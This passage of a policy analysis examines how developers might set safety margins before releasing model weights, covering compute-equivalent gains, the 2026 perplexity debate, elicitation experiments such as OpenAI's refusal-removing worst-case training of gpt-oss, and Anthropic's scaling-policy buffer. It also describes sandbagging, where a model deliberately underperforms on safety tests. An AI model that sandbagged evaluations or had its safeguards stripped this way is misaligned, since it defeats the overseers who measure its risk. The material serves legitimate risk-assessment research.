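For example, an enhancement might raise a mathematics score from 50% to 73%, a rise of 1 in log-odds. If b_maths is 1, the CEG is 10. On a dangerous suite with a slope of 2, the method predicts a rise of 2 in log-odds, which would take the hypothetical model from 20% to 65%. If b_maths is 2 and the slope on the dangerous suite is 1, the predicted rise for the same mathematics gain is 0.5, which would take the model from 20% to only 29%.

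The transfer assumes that an enhancement helps each field in proportion to how much extra compute helps it. There is no general reason to expect this, since extra pre-training gives a model both more facts and better reasoning, while a verifier adds no facts. The assumption fails even within mathematics. If it held, Minerva's fine-tuning would have had the same CEG on MATH and GSM8k, but the fitted estimates were 1,700 on MATH and 5 on GSM8k.

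Biology and cybersecurity probably need separate treatment. Writing a working exploit is close to ordinary programming, so gains measured on coding tests are at least a plausible starting point for cybersecurity. Troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure depends more on knowledge that people rarely write down. Coding tests might greatly overstate the gain on that task, or greatly understate it if the gain comes from searching scientific papers.

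### Narrow enhancements and general compute

The release rule treats even a narrow enhancement as if someone had trained a larger model. This matters because most dangerous projects need several skills at once.

A narrow enhancement can be much less dangerous than its CEG suggests. Suppose a task requires a model to recall the right facts, which it does 40% of the time, and then calculate correctly, which it does 50% of the time. If the two are independent, the model succeeds 20% of the time. A calculator that made every calculation correct would raise the success rate to 40%, still below the threshold of 50%, even if the calculator's CEG on arithmetic tests were in the thousands. A larger model that recalled the facts 70% of the time and calculated correctly 80% of the time would succeed 56% of the time, which is above the threshold.

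The opposite can also happen. A model that recalls the facts 95% of the time and calculates correctly 21% of the time also scores about 20%. The same calculator would raise its score to 95%, a much larger gain than ten times the compute would be likely to produce. A developer can tell which kind of model it has by examining the failed tasks. If nearly all the failures have one cause, and a cheap tool would fix it, the developer should add the tool and test again instead of relying on a general allowance.

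Some enhancements are hard to classify as narrow or general. Davidson and colleagues mention research suggesting that when a small model learns from a larger one's answers, it may improve only on the kinds of task those answers cover. Orca was trained this way but still seemed remarkably general, perhaps because its training questions were so varied. Someone who wanted to improve a released model at one dangerous task would not need that variety.

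### From the suite to real harm

The calculation also assumes that a score of 50% on the suite marks a real change in what someone could do with the model. Scores usually rank models by danger in roughly the right order, but the same increase in score can add different amounts of danger. Going from 45% to 50% might mean that the model solves a few more exercises of a kind it could already solve, or that it can now do the one step it was missing for a complete attack. The developer should therefore choose T based on which tasks a model would have to complete, rather than picking a round number.

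An average score also doesn't show how reliable the model is. A model that scores 20% might always complete the same 20 tasks out of 100 and never the rest, or it might complete each task one time in five. Someone with five attempts at each task, and a way to recognise success, would still complete only 20% of the tasks with the first kind of model but about 67% with the second. Many hacking tasks are easy to retry, so a suite score based on single attempts can seriously understate the danger. Such a score may be more realistic for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks and uses scarce materials, though a written test doesn't measure the practical skill the procedure requires.

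### The 2026 debate about perplexity

All of this uses the scale of pre-training as the unit. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data showing how well such a unit tracks capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. Developers usually quote its logarithm, the same kind of quantity as the error in the formula applied to GPT-3 earlier. Unlike training compute, perplexity also reflects better data and algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good base model with half the compute, the perplexity stays the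 same.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic. Kaplan agreed that this loss, as it is also called, is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The one that matters most for a safety margin is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) give the figures for four OpenAI models:

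| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI scores.

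GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four, but o1 and o3 were more capable. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. A safety margin needs an upper bound on capability, but according to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set only a lower bound.

The same figures give a rough CEG for reasoning training on a general index. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, o1 15.5 more and o3 22 more. If GPT-4.5 took between 5 and 10 times the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, and equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points, the CEG would be 12 to 35 for o1 and 34 to 160 for o3. These estimates are higher than Epoch AI's central estimate of about 10, but they depend on a guessed compute ratio and a single pair of models. They also include the benefit of longer thinking.

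The exchange therefore shows that a developer cannot predict gains from reinforcement learning from the base model, but not that those gains are impossible to express in compute. If a developer fitted f to ordinary chat models and then applied it to a reasoning model's compute, the predicted score would be much too low. Starting the curve from the release model's own measured score avoids this error for techniques already applied, but the allowance m still has to cover later ones.

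The relation between loss and capability has also changed over time, so a conversion between them fitted in 2023 would have failed in both 2024 and 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that the ECI did not speed up to a similar degree. Epoch AI dates the ECI's own acceleration to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, after which the best scores grew almost twice as fast. OpenAI's loss shows no such change in 2024. METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which might explain the mismatch in 2026, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes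 this as a hypothesis.

### How far a fixed base model can improve

The most useful result for open weights came from an outside group. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that rate did not depend on better perplexity.

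Ivanov's rate is closer to what a developer needs than a general rate of AI progress, because a published base model's perplexity is fixed while post-training methods continue to improve. If the log-odds on the hypothetical suite rose by 0.1 with each ECI point, the model would need about 14 more points to raise its score from 20% to 50%. At Ivanov's rate that would take two years, or between one and a half and three years across the interval.

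The rate still doesn't measure improvement in one set of weights. The developer of each of the 19 models did its own post-training, often with a large budget. Two base models with equal perplexity can also differ in how well they respond to reinforcement learning, and newer ones may be better prepared for it. Ivanov was also unsure whether the result would hold for the strongest closed models.

One objection to OpenAI's figures was that they came from a small set of the company's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that the choice of code, web text or other material made little difference to the main result, which weakens the objection, at least for open models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises a separate concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected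 for the change.

### The missing link to dangerous abilities

Like compute, perplexity has no fixed relation to any particular ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes perplexity's detachment from actionable evaluations. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but it could report this only once the model existed. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A developer would need such a prediction to place a biology threshold on that scale.

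Perplexity is also easy to distort. In an extreme case given by Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model would have infinite perplexity because it never writes the letter Z. 机器之心 lists subtler methods from Kaplan's post, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers never see perplexity, so a developer sacrifices almost nothing by making it look worse. A low score on a broad index would be harder to fake, because the developer would have to make the product itself worse or lie.

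### Reasons to keep a compute unit

Compute still has practical advantages over the alternatives, such as giving unrelated tests a common scale. Eight-point gains on a chemistry exam and a hacking suite cannot be compared directly. But if ten times the compute adds 4 points to the chemistry score and 20 to the hacking score, a developer can see that the chemistry gain is much larger relative to what scaling would bring.

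A developer also knows the compute of a training run before it starts, when the plan is still easy to change. With an allowance of 10 and a slope of 1, the developer in the example could train a model with up to 2.4 times as much compute and still release it. With a slope of 2, it would have to use about half as much. Perplexity can be measured only as training proceeds, and a score on the dangerous suite means little until post-training is finished. An auditor can also check a compute figure against hardware records without judging whether the developer elicited the model properly.

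These advantages apply only to a family whose methods stay the same. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers total training compute a far worse guide to capability than loss, because algorithms have improved so quickly. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who calculated a safe amount of compute in January and then adopted better training data in June would need to re-estimate the curve before using it. Compute is therefore better for planning how large a model to train than for deciding whether to publish it, since a developer with a finished model can test enhancements on the dangerous suite directly.

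## Measuring the remaining gain by trying to improve the model

Before release, a developer can try to improve its own model with the best techniques available and record how much the model's score on dangerous tasks rises, rather than rely on gains measured on other models. This rise measures at least part of the remaining gain, but it depends on the testers' skill, how much they spend and how well trained the model was when they began.

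### METR's work on GPT-4

METR published an early test of this kind in March 2024. Its example protocol for evaluating models recommended a safety margin for later enhancements, and METR wanted a rough idea of how much a modest effort could improve a model. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some involved ordinary computer work, such as repairing a faulty server or writing a simple web service. Others were closer to research, such as answering difficult science questions using a browser. An agent had to complete each task alone, using up to 500,000 tokens.

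METR first ran the base model of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that let it execute commands, and included an example of an agent at work in the prompt. The model completed 5% of the tasks. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added tools for browsing and editing files, improved the prompts, and fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%.

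OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 26 percentage points before rounding, and METR's work added 8. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, since each of the two scores had a margin of error of plus or minus 6 points.

METR observed that 26 points was about as much as its best agent gained from running on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it gave no compute figures for the two models. If GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute, the interpolation formula gives:

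CEG of METR's improvements = 10^(8/26) ≈ 2

On the same assumption, OpenAI's post-training had a CEG of about 10.

The factor of ten is a guess, but a different guess changes the CEG of METR's work only a little. At 1.5 orders of magnitude, the top of the range given earlier for these two models, it is about 3. Using a logistic curve and keeping the factor of ten gives 1.7. (The curve matters more for the larger step, OpenAI's post-training, where it raises the CEG from 10 to 25.) Sampling error has a greater effect. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true improvement could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points, or a CEG between 1 and 4.

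METR gave reasons why its figures may be too high. It kept some families of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 agent succeed at them at least once, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents of about that strength. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. More work on those prompts would probably have raised the 5% and reduced the gain that METR attributed to OpenAI's post-training.

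The figures may also be too low. METR did not have the weights and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered training on examples but no reinforcement learning. It left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. It put most of its effort into GPT-4 and reused the results on GPT-3.5. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 might have done better, which would make the step between the models smaller and each point worth more compute. If the step were 20 points instead of 26, the CEG of METR's work would be 2.5.

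The choice of tasks limits what we can conclude from the experiment about open weights. Only two of the 195 tasks were cybersecurity exercises, and they carried 2% of the total weight, while question answering and reasoning made up about 60%. Agents could also submit only one answer and received no feedback on it. That ruled out scaffolds such as Reflexion and LATS, which greatly raised GPT-3.5's programming score in the earlier comparison.

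In a side result, METR found that two ready-made agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simplest scaffold when running the same model. A developer that tested its model with only one of these agents would have recorded too low a score, and outsiders could easily have improved on it by switching to a better scaffold.

### Specialised scaffolds on newer models

Companies have put a lot of work into programming scaffolds since GPT-4 was released. In February 2026, METR compared two of these, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the general scaffolds it normally uses, again measuring the length of task that a model could complete with each.

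Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own scaffolds. METR resampled its tasks many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is about chance. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, although that difference was not statistically significant either.

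This suggests that a scaffold adds little once a developer has trained a model to act as an agent and tested it in a competent general scaffold. But Codex and Claude Code are designed for a person to check in on the work, and nobody did so in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could moderately improve the agents.

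The best general scaffold also seemed to differ between models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model compare them. A developer should therefore try at least two scaffolds. It should also read the transcripts of surprising failures. METR did this and found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, which makes a model look weaker than it is.

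### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

METR could not change the weights of the models it tested, but OpenAI could. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the relevant field, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could train the model substantially further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

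OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It then trained one version for each field with the methods it uses for its own reasoning models. The biology version was trained on questions from public, internal and synthetic sources while using a web browser. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or file to find a hidden string. OpenAI kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

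The biology scores rose substantially, but mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser more. On written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task. Taking a majority vote over many answers did not improve scores on the two biology tests where OpenAI tried it.

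OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged below "High" capability. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, the two models scored about the same.

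Among open models, the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology. On SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI did not give the other open models the same training, so the real gap in worst-case capability was probably smaller than the measured one. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training.

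The training improved cybersecurity performance very little. The score on professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, succeeded without hints in simulated networks that require a longer series of steps. OpenAI tried several other techniques, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger model, but none added more than four points.

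OpenAI's explanation is that removing refusals and adding a browser, which had both helped in biology, could help little here. The original model never refused the hacking exercises, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, making mistakes with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in general agent work, so a little more training on hacking did not fix these problems.

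According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field even with this training. This finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study comes closer to measuring a remaining gain for an open-weight release than any published CEG, because the developer applied the enhancements to the release model and scored it on dangerous tasks. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that it may not have reached the maximum gain. The training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were basic and did not divide work between several agents. Further pre-training might also add more than reinforcement learning where the danger comes from the model's knowledge rather than its reasoning.

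OpenAI cut several of its biology datasets by about half before pre-training gpt-oss, so an outsider might try to put that knowledge back. But the cut seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without it, scored about the same on biology once both models had stopped refusing. Removing the material altogether may work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment that filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pre-training data. The filtering made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as methods applied after pre-training did. A developer can therefore reduce the remaining gain as well as measure it, at least for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge.

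The comparison with o3 is also out of date. It was reassuring in August 2025 because o3 was below High. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A new open model that scores just below its developer's best closed model could now be well past the High threshold.

### A gain of 40% for less than $36

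A much cheaper experiment produced a much larger gain. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) allowed an imagined adversary eight hours of computing on a single H100 AI chip or the equivalent, which cost less than $36. They found that this could improve an open model's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%, with no help from human experts or a stronger model.

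The 40% is relative to the starting score. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the exercises on average, so a 40% improvement takes it to about 81%, a rise of 23 percentage points. In the same terms, METR's rise from 30% to 38% is a 27% improvement, and OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 is a 500% improvement. Relative figures are easy to misread when the starting scores differ this much.

The test had only 36 exercises, all from a competition for high-school students, so the improvement amounts to about eight more solved exercises. The starting score counts a single attempt at each exercise, while the best improved scores count an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Counting several attempts is fair for an attacker who can retry freely, for instance on their own copy of a program. It would overstate the threat to a live system that locks the account after a few failures,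 and Wei and colleagues found smaller improvements when the agent had only one attempt.

Nobody has measured how well larger plain models in the same family do on these exercises, so there is no reliable CEG estimate for this result. On a logistic curve, the rise from 58% to 81% is about 1.1 in log-odds. The CEG would be about 14 with a slope of 1 and about 4 with a slope of 2.

### Why the results differ

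The table sets the three attempts to improve a model side by side.

| | METR, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 (hacking) | Wei and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters |
| Access | Hosted model and a fine-tuning service | Weights and OpenAI's own training methods | Weights |
| Resources | Staff time and 8,947 human ratings | An adversary with millions of dollars | Under $36 of computing |
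| Tasks | Mixed, mostly question answering | Professional exercises and simulated networks | High-school exercises |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 12 on the exercises | 1 at first, then several |
| Change in score | 30% to 38% | Slight, within the margin of error | 58% to over 81% |

Spending cannot explain the pattern, since the smallest budget produced the largest gain. A more likely reason is that Wei and colleagues started with a model whose developer had left more room for improvement. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was relatively small and had not gone through the long reinforcement learning that gpt-oss had. METR's experiment shows the same effect within a single model, where the first round of post-training added about three times as many points as everything METR did afterwards.

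The number of attempts probably matters as much. OpenAI gave its models 12 attempts at each exercise from the start, so its baseline already included most of the benefit of retrying. Wei and colleagues counted that benefit as part of the improvement. Both choices are reasonable, but a developer that reports a score for one attempt has to leave more room in its margin for retries than one that reports a score for 12.

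Difficulty also affects how much improvement a test can show. An agent that solves 58% of the exercises is close to solving many of the others. On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. A model can get considerably better at the early steps of an attack and still score zero because it never finishes, so OpenAI's result shows that the modified model could not complete the attack, but not that the training had no effect. A developer can avoid this problem by recording how many steps the model completes.

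Even retries have limits on hard tasks. OpenAI fitted a curve to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. It thought a well-funded group could afford this when searching publicly available code for flaws, but that needing so many attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Access to the weights allows more kinds of improvement, but OpenAI's result shows that it does not guarantee a large one. For a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent, these experiments suggest that a competent team using the techniques available at the time would plausibly achieve a gain of about a factor of 2 on general agent work. They do not rule out a larger gain for a lightly trained model, or on tasks that an attacker can easily retry and where success is obvious.

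### Tests on newer open-weight models

Developers of newer open models have followed only part of OpenAI's procedure. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned versions of Inkling mentioned earlier had their refusals suppressed, which is only the first half of that procedure. For gpt-oss in cybersecurity, that half alone would have revealed nothing, because the model never refused the exercises.

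Thinking Machines had help from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, which tried to draw dangerous abilities out of Inkling in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. FAR.AI and the three other outside groups found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models. Thinking Machines published these conclusions without the scores for its fine-tuned versions, so outsiders cannot calculate how much difference the fine-tuning made.

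Testers learned even less from refusals with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on them. The developer of a model like this has to look for any remaining gain by improving its skill, since there are no refusals left to remove.

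The most informative 2026 result comes from tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens. CAISI ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than their refusal policies.

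A model in this position could have a large remaining gain. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and Kimi K3 sometimes completes the attack. Further training often makes that kind of occasional success more reliable. The modified gpt-oss never finished a simulated network without hints, so training had very little to reinforce. But one success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of Kimi K3's success rate, which could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%. A developer would want far more attempts before relying on it.

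### Better-funded improvers

A test that assumes a certain budget reveals little about what someone with a larger budget could achieve. Legitimate companies' budgets are relevant here as well as criminals'. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its coding model Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on a large collection of text that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

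Performance rose throughout the reinforcement learning. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in Cursor's own scaffold. The Thinking Machines model card lists the unmodified Kimi K2.5 at 51.3% on version 2.1 of that test, in the best available scaffold. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, so the gain of about ten points is only a rough estimate.

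Cursor also reports that the success rate over several attempts rose together with the average during its reinforcement learning run, which means that training brought new solutions within reach. A developer could therefore underestimate the ceiling by giving the unmodified model many attempts at each task and counting any success. That shortcut would work if reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at solutions it could already find within a few attempts, as some researchers have argued.

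The other shortcut is to treat the base model as fixed. Cursor's continued pre-training steadily lowered the model's perplexity on code, and in a smaller experiment with a Qwen model, versions with lower loss gained more from subsequent reinforcement learning. An estimate based on a fixed base model, such as the yearly rate from models of equal perplexity, can therefore be too low if someone pays for more pre-training.

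The size of the largest models limits who can do this work. Running Inkling at full precision takes at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, and even a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the risk from malicious modification of such models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, but it also points out that a group can share a modified version once it exists. A criminal who couldn't afford the training may still be able to download the result. The adversary in a pre-release test should therefore be at least as capable as the best-funded group likely to publish an improved version. That group may have no harmful purpose, since, as OpenAI noted, dangerous skill can be a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work.

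### Techniques that do not exist yet

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the testers in this kind of test as substitutes for the people who might misuse the model. Their result is an upper bound on the risk only if they are at least as capable as those people. For example, 100 full-time contractors could probably substitute for all the lone terrorists who might use a model, since the contractors would be more numerous and better trained. But no team can substitute for several years of work by the whole machine learning research community.

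Redwood Research suggests two ways to deal with methods that keep improving. A developer can forecast the improvement, or it can repeat the test as new methods appear and respond if the model becomes dangerous. A developer that publishes its weights can rely only on the forecast, which is subject to the uncertainty in the growth rates discussed earlier.

The test still gives the forecast a better starting point. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model scored 20% on dangerous tasks, and the threshold was 50%. If the developer's best attempt at improvement raises the score to 28%, then on a curve with a slope of 1, the compute-equivalent gain needed to reach the threshold falls from 24 times the training compute to about 9 times. The developer should then use 28% as the measured score, and the remaining factor of 9 has to cover both future techniques and whatever its testers failed to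 try.

Wei and colleagues recommend that testers reduce the second part by raising the number of attempts and the number of steps per attempt until the score stops rising, and that they publish evidence that it has. This covers two of the simplest ways to improve an agent, but it does not establish an upper limit for every possible modification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously under realistic tampering.

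### Models that underperform when tested

A model may also perform below its ability in a test, in which case even a skilled team would underestimate the gain. Redwood Research lists several possible causes. A model might retain an aversion to harmful tasks after the developer trains it to comply. It might imitate how people work when another strategy would suit it better. Or it might recognise a safety test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

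Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is the main remedy, because it penalises poor performance whatever the cause. It works best when the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks and the developer can recognise good work. Good work is harder to recognise in biology than in hacking, because graders may not be able to tell when a plausible plan falls short of the model's best. A sandbagging model could also avoid trying its best strategies during reinforcement learning, so training could not reinforce them.

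Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were barely capable of such deception and could not carry it out reliably. That judgement needs rechecking for each new model. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, test Inkling for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated.

Researchers can also build a model that underperforms on purpose and check whether fine-tuning recovers its full ability. Redwood Research considers this useful but incomplete evidence. A model that learned to underperform on its own might do so through a different mechanism, and the test can only confirm that fine-tuning restores a level of ability the researchers had already seen.

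## Margins in company policies and regulation

In 2023, Anthropic set a safety margin as a multiple of compute and withdrew the figure thirteen months later. Regulators and other developers have since adopted the idea of a margin, mostly without specifying a number.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) gave the figure in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect that September. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protections than the last. Anthropic placed its models at level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model approached the next level before the required protections were ready.

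Because a company tests a model only at intervals, it can train past a threshold without noticing. Anthropic therefore committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning below the level that worried it, and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The tests should then give a warning at 10²⁵. A model just below that point would pass, and Anthropic could train it to almost 4 × 10²⁵ before testing again. The next test would give the warning with a factor of about 1.5 in effective compute left before the danger level, so training could continue safely while the evaluations ran.

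Most of the buffer was therefore for further training, which left only a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Lifland and colleagues' central estimate was that enhancements add a gain of tenfold a year, or a factor of 1.8 in three months. If the model's effective compute also grew fourfold in those three months, the total would be about 7, which is more than the buffer. At their slowest rate, the total would be just under 6. These rates are rough, and effective compute already captures some progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledged that, because of the pace of post-training, higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling or a larger buffer.

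Version 1.0 also required Anthropic to count improvements that were already known. A model belonged at level 3 if it could do the dangerous tasks immediately, or after post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. That post-training included the best fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompts that Anthropic knew of at the time, so the buffer had to cover only improvements that came later. Anthropic also reasoned that someone could almost certainly remove a model's refusals for less than 1% of the training cost, so refusals probably didn't affect a model's level.

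The 1% limit excludes some techniques in the 2023 survey, such as the fine-tuning used to make Orca and Minerva. A well-funded group could afford either kind of fine-tuning for many open-weight models, so a developer that copied this limit would need to account separately for more expensive fine-tuning.

Anthropic treated the buffer of 6 as a target rather than a minimum. If a model triggered a warning, Anthropic could write new tests and continue if it concluded that the old tests had left a buffer of more than 6 and the model was not close to being dangerous. This avoids needless pauses for a hosted model, but once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot correct a buffer that turns out to be too small.

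### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice, in October 2024 and February 2026. The table shows what happened to the testing schedule and the buffer.

| Version | When Anthropic reassesses its models | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4 times effective compute, and every three months | 6 times |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | After 4 times effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements | Informal forecasts, no number |
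| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models | No number |

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the changes in version 2.0. Testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods. Anthropic also wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the buffer's precise size. It replaced both the 1% rule and the factor of 6 with general requirements to match the effort a real adversary would make and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

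When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0 and found that, in one domain, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

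The review also found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. Leaving these out makes the score too low, so the buffer must first make up for the developer's omission. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

This experience is probably the best available evidence on whether a developer can maintain a margin measured in compute. Anthropic knew the training compute of its own family of models and could run any tests it wanted on them, but it still could not show that its warning point was a factor of 6 in compute below the danger threshold. As described earlier, this is because it is difficult to estimate how quickly scores on dangerous tasks rise with compute when every available model is still below the threshold.

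Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the wording that replaced the buffer. A model needed a full assessment if its effective compute, as measured by tests in risky fields, had grown fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate the effect of these methods more precisely. It already knew about compute-equivalent gains, since a footnote there links to the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues.

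The full assessment asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined widely accessible techniques as those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Under this test, the margin has to cover ordinary progress in prompts and scaffolds but not surprising advances. A developer publishing weights that will be used for several years has less reason to exclude surprising advances, because some will probably occur in that time.

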